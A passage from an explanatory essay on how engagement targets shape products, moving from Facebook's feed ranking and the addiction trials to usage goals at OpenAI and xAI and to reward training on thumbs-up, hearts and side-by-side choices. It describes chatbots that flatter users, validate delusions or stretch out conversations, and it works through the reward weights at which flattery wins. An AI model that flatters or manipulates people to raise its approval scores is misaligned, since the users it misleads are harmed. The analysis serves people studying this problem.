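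The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but it also reduced the number of times people opened Facebook, which the company called "sessions" and executives watched closely. In a summary on the internal network, the team wrote that "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" and that this had motivated them to try something else. Facebook approved the second version, which covered more posts but demoted each of them less. It left more objectionable material in people's feeds and didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

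This is probably the closest precedent for a chatbot company's launch decision. Facebook had a direct measure of what users thought was harmful, a model that used that measure, and an experiment comparing the result with ordinary use, and it chose the version that kept people coming back. The published account doesn't give how much sessions fell, so we can't tell how much use the company was unwilling to lose.

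Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true and still fit the summary, since a team can have several criteria and reject a version that fails one of them. The company sometimes put quality first for a while. Days after the 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers, and mainstream outlets became more visible. Employees asked to keep the change. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary.

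### Less time but more daily users

Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change in a note to staff after Haugen came forward. He wrote that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company focused on profit would do that (GoLocalProv, *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*).

The internal tests support him on time spent. The well-known figure of 50 million hours a day does not, because Facebook (2018) told investors that it came from changes made in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. The MSI ranking came later. In the same internal tests, time spent fell but daily use mostly improved, and investors saw the daily user count every quarter. So although his reply is a good answer to the charge that Facebook was maximising time, it does little to rebut the charge that the company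 was pursuing engagement.

Facebook also disputed the harm, arguing in an internal memo that political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed and had fallen in several countries where social media use was high. This is a reasonable argument against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarisation, but the company's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded hostile posts.

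Experiments during the 2020 US election offer some support for Meta. Researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users and removed reshared posts for others. Removing reshares cut the proportion of political content in people's feeds by nearly 20%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Yet Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that neither change had a substantive effect on polarisation. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the chronological feed also showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

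Meta paid the research costs and collaborated with the academics, according to the acknowledgements in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The design of the experiments is a bigger limitation, because they changed what some users saw while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else's ranked feed. If the main damage came from a party posting more attacks, users in both groups would have been affected, and comparing them wouldn't detect it.

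In the experiments, people whose feeds had no ranking algorithm spent far less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, according to Fortune (2023). A ranking system can apparently increase usage a lot with little effect on users' politics.

### Time-spent goals in court

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued social media companies over harm to young people. In the first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. When Zuckerberg testified in February 2026, her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned him about several internal goals.

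In a 2016 email, Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years, Good Morning America reported. Another document contained a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, according to WYSU (2026), although the app's minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. Lanier contrasted both documents with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he didn't give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent.

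Zuckerberg answered that the company once had such goals but that he had dropped them in favour of "utility and value". Both of his statements could be true if he dropped the goals before he spoke to Congress. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which fits his account.

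Some later documents fit this account less well. In a 2022 performance review, Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, described his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Lanier also showed the jury "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That 15% increase over three years is larger than the 12% in the 2016 email. Zuckerberg distinguished between expecting people to use an app more and telling a team to make them do so, and the milestones may be only forecasts, but it is harder to call the goal in Mosseri's review a forecast.

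Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg conceded that this could be true in general but didn't think it applied to Meta. The disagreement matters beyond this case because a company that measures only time spent can't tell whether people find its product useful or use it compulsively.

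*Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years, said the company often framed growth goals internally as maximising engagement, opens per day and time spent. Stonelake is suing Meta over other matters and was speaking to a reporter, not testifying.

### The verdicts

Juries have decided only a few of these claims, and Meta is contesting what they decided.

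| Case | Outcome | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaley v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both negligent in March and awarded $6 million | Judge refused a new trial in June; Meta appealed in July |
| New Mexico v. Meta, harm to children | Jury set a $375 million penalty in March; judge added $567 million in August | Meta said it would appeal |
| State attorneys general v. Meta | Settlements in August worth up to $18 billion | Meta agreed to changes for teenagers |
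| Second Los Angeles test case | Every company settled, Snap last | Ended during jury selection, with no verdict |

The Los Angeles jury found that negligence by both Meta and Google was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google also planned an appeal for YouTube. Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that the New Mexico jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Meta responds that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

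The settlements do not establish fault. The largest, Meta's $17 billion settlement with 47 states, ended a federal trial (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial stopped when Snap settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, November). In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that penalty concerns privacy and the handling of hate speech (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal that penalty too.

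We learn less about user metrics from these verdicts than from the documents. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. The open questions were whether it had addicted users in a way the law recognises and whether this had caused their injuries. Kaley's lawyers also concentrated on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, because Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Her verdict therefore did not rule on the 2018 ranking change.

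Investors barely reacted to the New Mexico ruling in August. The $942 million total was under 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, and the shares fell by less than half a percent in after-hours trading, compared with a 26% fall the day after Facebook reported its first loss of daily users. The settlement later that month was much larger, at $17 billion, or more than a quarter of a year's profit.

### From ranking posts to training a model

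Chatbot companies face a measurement problem similar to Facebook's. Facebook counted comments to measure meaningful interaction, and a chatbot company can count thumbs-up clicks or return visits to measure how helpful its answers are. Either company can raise its count without improving what the count is supposed to represent. xAI has also used a time-based metric taken directly from the social media platform X.

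Facebook's ranking could reward anger because a furious comment earned as many points as a kind one. But someone furious with a chatbot is unlikely to click the thumbs-up, so training on that signal should favour answers people approve of, which is why the problem with chatbots is flattery rather than outrage.

Another difference is that Facebook's algorithm could only choose among posts that people had written, while training a chatbot changes the model that writes the answers. Publishers and political parties took months to notice what did well on Facebook and write more of it, and some of them disliked doing so. A chatbot can adapt without publishers, and after training it can produce flattery that nobody had written before.

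Choosing which model to release is closer to what Facebook did when it selected the weaker "bad for the world" filter. But a feed is different for each person, while a new model usually reaches everyone who uses the product. A ranking weight is also easier to correct than a model's habit of agreeing with people. Facebook could set the value of the angry emoji to zero and leave everything else alone, but no single number controls how readily a model agrees. The model's maker can restore an earlier version or retrain it, and either may change other behaviour too.

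Facebook also had a stronger reason than a subscription chatbot company to want more use of any kind, because nearly all of its revenue came from advertising. A chatbot subscriber who sends twice as many messages pays the same fee and costs more to serve, so the chatbot company mainly needs that person to renew.

A social network can argue that it merely carries other people's speech. Nick Clegg, who used to run Meta's global affairs, thinks generative AI complicates that defence because companies build and deploy the systems that people talk to, according to *Nick Clegg urges Britain to rediscover optimism*. Courts and legislatures are still working out what chatbot makers owe their users, but a company whose model praises a bad business plan can't say that someone else wrote the praise.

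## Usage targets inside AI companies

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI staff cared more about whether a demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people than about how many people used it. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, remembers this as "controversial at the time" because colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the chatbot.

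Turley gave this account to the New York Times for an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They write that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and that it was a factor in that month's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update.

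A user count becomes a target when managers tell staff to raise it. Even without a target, a company needs hourly figures to know how many computers to run, and a product team with no usage data would struggle to tell whether a new feature worked.

### Code Orange

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's Slack as their source for the message, and Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reported the 5% goal.

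The safer version was GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to The Information, users also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they had expected, so "not connecting" doesn't necessarily mean "not flattering enough". The phrase is the reporters' paraphrase, and Turley's exact words might settle what he meant.

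The team's goal was set in daily users, while OpenAI usually publishes a weekly figure. Someone who opens ChatGPT only on Mondays counts as one weekly user but adds just one-seventh of a user to the daily average. If that person starts using it every day, the daily average rises by six-sevenths of a user and the weekly total stays the same. A daily target therefore rewards a team for getting existing users to return more often, even when the published number doesn't change.

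The team could have met the goal without attracting anyone new. If a quarter of monthly users open ChatGPT on a typical day, raising that share to 26.25% would increase daily users by 5%. Each monthly user would need to open it on only one more day in every 80, on average. A change in the model's manner that most users wouldn't notice could plausibly have that effect.

### What OpenAI told investors

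In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, discussed ChatGPT's growth with investors on a private call. Alex Heath's newsletter Sources published details from someone on the call, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025). When an investor asked about outside research firms that had reported stalled growth, Friar at first disputed their data, then acknowledged that time spent on ChatGPT had declined slightly after the company introduced content restrictions in early August. OpenAI planned to loosen the rules for adults starting in December.

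The Information published its own report on 25 November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). The Information's account of the investor calls, as summarised in BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December*, is much the same: time spent in the app had declined slightly since the restrictions. BGR describes these as parental controls and limits on teenagers' conversations about suicide and adult subjects.

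These restrictions are content policy. They determine which subjects the chatbot will discuss and with whom, while sycophancy concerns how it treats the user's views and work on any subject. A chatbot that refuses to write erotica can still overpraise a user's poems. The call is therefore evidence that OpenAI told investors a safety measure had reduced engagement, but it isn't evidence that making the model less flattering had reduced it.

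Friar's reported statement was also about time spent, which can fall for each user while the number of users rises. None of these accounts gives the size of the decline or separates teenagers from adults. The cause is also uncertain, because in the same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and, on 4 August, began reminding people to take a break during long sessions. Either change could have reduced the time people spent, which was the purpose of the reminders.

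OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." Three months later, when investors asked about weaker growth, finance chief Sarah Friar reportedly attributed it partly to less time in the product. That doesn't prove the August statement was insincere, since Friar was answering a question and a company can be unhappy with a metric without setting targets for it. But investors evidently wanted to know about engagement, and OpenAI had a remedy to offer them.

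The projections in The Information's report help explain why user growth mattered so much. In July 2025 about 35 million people, roughly 5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI projected about 220 million by 2030, or 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users. The paying share would rise 1.7-fold and weekly users about 3.7-fold, so most of the projected growth in subscribers depended on getting more users.

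ChatGPT grew from 250 million weekly users in September 2024 to over 800 million by the autumn of 2025, or about 9% a month. The Code Orange goal of 5% more daily users over the last two or three months of the year is about 2% a month. Weekly and daily users can grow at different rates, but the managers who set that goal probably didn't expect the earlier pace to return soon.

In early 2026, OpenAI leaders told investors that growth had picked up again because of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and did better at workplace tasks, according to The Information. This explanation is more relevant to sycophancy than anything reported from the November call, although warmth isn't the same as sycophancy. The leaders credited both improvements, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the growth.

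The recovery may also have been brief. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. At 10% a month, 900 million weekly users in February would have become about 1.75 billion by September, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion.

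### The adult-content plan

OpenAI had reasons to be wary of adult content long before the investor call. In 2020 it supplied its technology to Replika, whose customers created AI friends and often fell in love with them. OpenAI employees argued over whether to allow this. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks" and that some of the harm to users "was foreseen".

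In August 2025 the YouTuber Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He replied that many things could increase growth or revenue but would conflict with OpenAI's aims for ChatGPT, and gave an example: "We haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." The Information pointed out that in mid-October he announced that ChatGPT would "treat adults as adults" and allow erotica. This moved ChatGPT towards something he had recently described as a way to boost growth, though it wasn't quite a reversal, because erotic text isn't an avatar.

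Altman said OpenAI could relax its restrictions because it had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. Ji, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025), thought the company might be trying to keep its market share while winning users from specialised services such as Replika. Both explanations could be true. Altman made the announcement before the November call, so the call can't have prompted it, though Friar could use the announcement to reassure investors.

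OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's "adult mode" in December 2025. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's apps, told reporters that month that it would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. In late March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI had already delayed the feature twice, and staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was refocusing on other products, TechSpot reported. It also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

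The investors' objections suggest that investors do not always push for engagement. They hold shares in the whole company, so a feature that brings people back more often may not be worth having if it also leads to lawsuits or puts off business customers. But investors are less likely to hear about a flattering model before release than an erotic one, because flattery is less conspicuous.

### Code red

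On 1 December 2025, Altman raised the alert to "code red" in a memo to staff, writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". The Wall Street Journal and The Information both reported on the memo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited its own source in reporting that Altman had called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot. OpenAI would delay advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalised, according to the Irish Examiner's *OpenAI CEO declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT amid rising competition*.

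Making a chatbot faster or more reliable does not make it sycophantic. A later Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reports a more troubling instruction, in which Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, and OpenAI's reliance on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic earlier that year.

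Internal dashboards tracked daily active users, and the reporters write that the earlier use of such signals had boosted engagement significantly. One person who worked on the model called the effect a "'wow' bump", not merely a statistically significant one. Without a figure, we can't compare this bump with the 5% goal, but the comment suggests that people at OpenAI judged a training method partly by its effect on daily use.

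Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by having people choose the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. A company can climb it by making its models' answers better or by making them more appealing at first sight, and the ranking doesn't measure whether people are still satisfied with an answer a week later.

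The memo shows that Altman wanted user data to shape the product at a time when he was worried about losing ground. Tangermann reads it as a decision to pursue engagement even if it meant more sycophancy, but the quoted words don't establish that. "Better" use of signals could mean heavier use, or it could mean filtering out the clicks that reward flattery. Schechner and colleagues also report that Altman thought the company had already mitigated the worst effects.

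### User active seconds

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Elon Musk promoted a different metric in meeting after meeting at xAI. It was called "user active seconds" and measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot Grok. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the Washington Post, attributes this account to two people who spoke to the newspaper. Musk and xAI did not respond to its detailed questions.

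Musk had used a similar measure in January 2024, when he announced that people were spending 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours, a day on X. *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reports that he considered this metric the "hardest to game". A source at the company explained that a bot counts as a daily user as long as it is logged in, whereas counting seconds excludes bots.

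That is a sensible reason for a social network to prefer seconds, but counting seconds only protects the number from being inflated by outsiders. A chatbot company can easily inflate it, because its own model controls the pace of the conversation. If Grok answers a question in one message and the user leaves after 30 seconds, the metric records 30 seconds. If it gives half an answer and asks whether the user would like to hear something surprising, the same question might take three minutes without giving the user anything extra.

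Instructions for Grok's companion characters came close to this. In computer code that the Post obtained and verified, xAI told one character to respond to a stalled conversation with "a fun question or a random story", and another to leave users "wanting more right now". It told a third, Ani, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. This is stronger evidence than the recollections of former staff because it is the company's own text. (Ani's instructions are almost the opposite of sycophancy, since a jealous companion makes demands on the user. A company that wants longer conversations has other methods besides flattery.)

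xAI loosened its rules on sexual content over the same months. It had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, according to two people, and another employee said that the team working on audio regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. A human resources note told recruiters to ask candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit work. For most of the year xAI's safety team had only two or three members.

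The Post presents the metric and the looser content rules as parts of one push for popularity. Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, more carefully describes this as an allegation by former employees. The allegation is plausible given the timing and the companion instructions, but no published document shows that Musk ordered the looser rules to raise user active seconds. Musk also wanted Grok to be edgier than its competitors from the start.

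Grok climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps into the top ten, and its average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January 2026 compared with the same days in December. Much of that rise came while newspapers around the world were covering Grok's sexualised images of real people, which led authorities in California, Britain and the European Union to open investigations. Curiosity about the scandal may have led to many of the downloads. Downloads also don't measure how long people spent in the app or whether they came back.

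### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI has given a better defence of its own measure than xAI has of counting seconds. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at how regularly they return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. The company argued that its interests match its users' because people it helps will want to subscribe long term.

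This is true of a great many uses. If ChatGPT gives someone a wrong answer about their lab results and their doctor corrects it, they may not ask again. A count of return visits also gives a company less reason to drag out conversations, because a two-minute visit counts as much as a five-hour one. But some behaviours bring people back without helping them, and others help people so well that they don't need to return. The table gives likely effects, not measured ones:

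| What the chatbot does | Return visits | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains lab results correctly and suggests questions for the doctor | More | Yes |
| Remembers a project so the user needn't explain it again | More | Usually |
| Lets someone rehearse a hard conversation with their boss | More | Yes, if the feedback is honest |
| Calls a weak business plan brilliant | Probably more | No |
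| Tells a lonely user that it understands them better than their friends do | Probably more | No |
| Teaches someone to fix their own spreadsheets | Fewer for that task | Yes |
| Suggests that a distressed user call a friend or a doctor | Possibly fewer | Yes |

The difference seems to depend on whether users can find out that the answer was bad. Broken code fails within minutes, so a programmer's decision to come back is informative. Someone who quits a job because a chatbot praised a bad business plan may not find out for a year, and may never blame the chatbot. Until then, each return visit counts as evidence of usefulness. OpenAI's subscription argument has the same weakness, because people can keep paying for something that makes them feel good but doesn't help them.

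The company had some evidence of this before it published its defence. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, the most frequent visitors weren't the people doing best, so visits alone are a poor measure of whether users are thriving.

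OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote that it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, since someone can like an answer "in the moment" and get nothing from it later. It could ask people weeks later whether the advice had worked out, or check whether a model that raises return visits also raises the share of users who finish what they came to do. The statement doesn't describe any such measure or give results from one. Published accounts of the Code Orange memo mention only one of its goals, a count of people, though the others may have covered benefit to users.

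### Other reasons for the targets

The reported wording of the two OpenAI memos does not mention investors. Turley's stated reason for Code Orange was competition, and he had good grounds for it. Even a company with no outside investors would have noticed that Gemini, Google's chatbot, was gaining on ChatGPT. According to Platformer, Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage had plateaued since the summer. In December, visits to Gemini's main web page rose by 28% and visits to ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb published by Fortune (2026).

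Competition and investor pressure are hard to separate because losing users to Google would also hurt OpenAI's valuation. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) lists Wall Street, chatbot users and Google as the pressures behind code red. Timing doesn't help much to separate them, since OpenAI was short of money and Gemini was gaining on it throughout the same autumn. The decision to delay advertising counts against the idea that Altman was chasing quick revenue to please investors, and it fits Friar's "flywheel", in which users come first and revenue follows.

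Ordinary product management also explains some of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference in December that much of code red was about improving chosen parts of the models faster. Most software companies track usage, and many set goals for it. That accounts well for Turley's early tracking, but less well for an alert to the entire staff with a percentage and a deadline.

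OpenAI may also have been giving users what they asked for. Some wanted GPT-4o's warmth back, and if OpenAI had ignored them, it could have been accused of deciding for adults what was good for them. But what users ask for can include flattery, so user demand explains why a company might make its model more agreeable without justifying that choice.

Users' indifference to smarter models may matter more than their complaints. Usage used to surge whenever OpenAI made a big upgrade to the model behind ChatGPT, but several employees told The Information that during 2025 gains in the model's intelligence didn't seem to matter to most users. If they were right, a team with a goal of 5% more daily users had more to gain from changing how the model talked to people than from making it better at mathematics.

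## How user behaviour becomes a training signal

Retention is hard to train a model on directly. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and when someone stops using a chatbot after 300 answers, nobody can tell which of them made the person leave. A company with a retention target has to train for it indirectly, which it can do in two ways.

An AI developer can train a reward model to predict a user signal tied to a particular answer, such as a thumbs-up, and include that prediction in the reward. Or it can train several candidate models, compare them in an A/B test with real users and release the one that people keep coming back to.

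When a company chooses among candidate models by retention, it favours any trait that correlates with retention, even if no training signal measured that trait, and the effect can build up over many releases. Suppose a company trains five candidates that differ slightly in how much they flatter, and that flattery and measured retention have a correlation of 0.3. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in retention, so it will typically be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than average (0.3 × 1.16). If the company starts each round from the last winner, with as much variation as before, eight releases will move the model by about 2.8 standard deviations. The 0.3 is made up, and with a correlation of zero there would be no drift.

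### From a click to a score

Meta has published more than most companies about turning clicks into rewards. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled each message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the zeros include wrong answers, dull answers and a great many good answers to people who never click on anything. The researchers assembled a million examples, choosing them so that 10% had hearts.

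They then trained a reward model to estimate, from up to ten turns of conversation, the probability P that the latest message would get a heart. The penalty for each example is −log P if the message got a heart and −log(1 − P) if it didn't. If the model gives a message a 10% chance and the user adds a heart, the penalty is 2.3, compared with 0.5 if the model had given it a 60% chance. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty.

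Side-by-side choices need a slightly different formula because the user compares two answers. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and sets

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that users will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 5 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

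Hearts come without any such comparison, so Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model could learn to rank answers from labels on single answers. They took a public set of preference pairs, dropped one answer from each pair, labelled the other good or bad, and trained a reward model on the result. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on whole pairs.

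The heart predictor ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. A false answer could therefore score very well if its tone was charming.

### How much weight flattery needs

Suppose a company combines predicted user approval with a main reward, which stands for accuracy and usefulness, and someone asks for an opinion on a short story they have written. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

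candid: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w = 1 − 0.8w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.3w is greater than 1 − 0.8w, or when w is above 0.4 / 1.1 (about 36%).

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The weight on approval at which flattery wins depends on the prompt. If the main reward barely distinguishes the two answers, giving 1.0 to the candid one and 0.9 to the flattering one, flattery wins at a weight of just 12.5%. As a company raises the weight, flattery should therefore appear first where the main reward differs least between the two answers, such as in opinions about people's poems, and last in arithmetic.

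Two changes that are harmless separately can also cross the threshold together. Suppose one team adds a thumbs-up signal with a weight of 20%, another adds a signal for continued conversation with the same weight, and both signals score the two answers as above. Each team tests its own change and finds that the candid answer still wins. With both changes, the combined weight is 40% and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI suspects that its April 2025 update, which added a thumbs-up signal among other changes, went wrong in roughly this way.

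The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model for user approval gave scores twice as large, 0.4 and 1.8, the threshold would fall from 36% to 22% even with the weights unchanged.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Unnamed people who worked on the models gave a fuller account of its methods to Schechner and colleagues for the Wall Street Journal's story about the code red memo. Low (2025) reprinted the details in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

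According to these people, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

The number of comparisons matters as well as their content. Suppose users choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 50.5% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons, chance alone can move an even split by a percentage point, so nobody would notice the preference. In a million, chance rarely moves it by more than a tenth of a point, so the preference stands out. A company with that much data can train on preferences so slight that users may be unaware of them.

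Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that also asks people to choose between two answers, it did far better than expected. Users may have liked the clarity of its answers, which science tests don't measure. But a model trained to win side-by-side comparisons would also be expected to do well there, regardless of which qualities made people prefer its answers.

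The same problem affects the release decision. OpenAI tracked an internal "win rate" based on similar comparisons. If a company trains a model to win comparisons and then judges it the same way, the evaluation can't reveal what the training got wrong, because a flattering answer does well in both.

The Journal's sources said some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. It didn't say how much weight each gets, so outsiders can't check how much changed. In its own account of April 2025, OpenAI mentioned side-by-side choices only as evidence in A/B tests, not as a reward, so the claim that it trained on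 them rests on the Journal's sources.

### Chai's longer conversations

Chai, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, was unusually open about wanting to retain users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described retention as the measure that commercial companies will often try to improve, and set out to improve it.

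The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send. The chatbot itself was not retrained. This method is cheaper than reinforcement learning and limits how far behaviour can change, since the reward model can only pick from what the chatbot would have written anyway.

The researchers took their labels from ordinary use. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user went on with the conversation. In another, it counted as good if the user didn't ask the chatbot to try again. A third required both. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

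| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would take retention from 10% to 13%. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points either way. In other experiments with more training data, conversations grew by as much as 70%.

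The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so length was a poor guide even to what Chai wanted commercially. The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper is a rough draft in places, with an "X" where some of the results should be. Chai's system is also very old by AI standards, and was built on a model with 6 billion parameters.

Chai's experiments measured use, while *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) also examined what the replies were like. BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, wrote 20 replies to each message, and a classifier picked one. When the classifier picked the reply most likely to get any response, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked these replies no better than BlenderBot's usual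 ones.

When the classifier selected replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the judges preferred the result. People respond to provocation, so a company that rewards continued conversation may get an argumentative chatbot, much as Facebook got angry posts when it counted comments. Rewarding joyful responses removes that incentive but creates one for flattery. Pang and colleagues didn't measure flattery.

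### Love reactions at Meta

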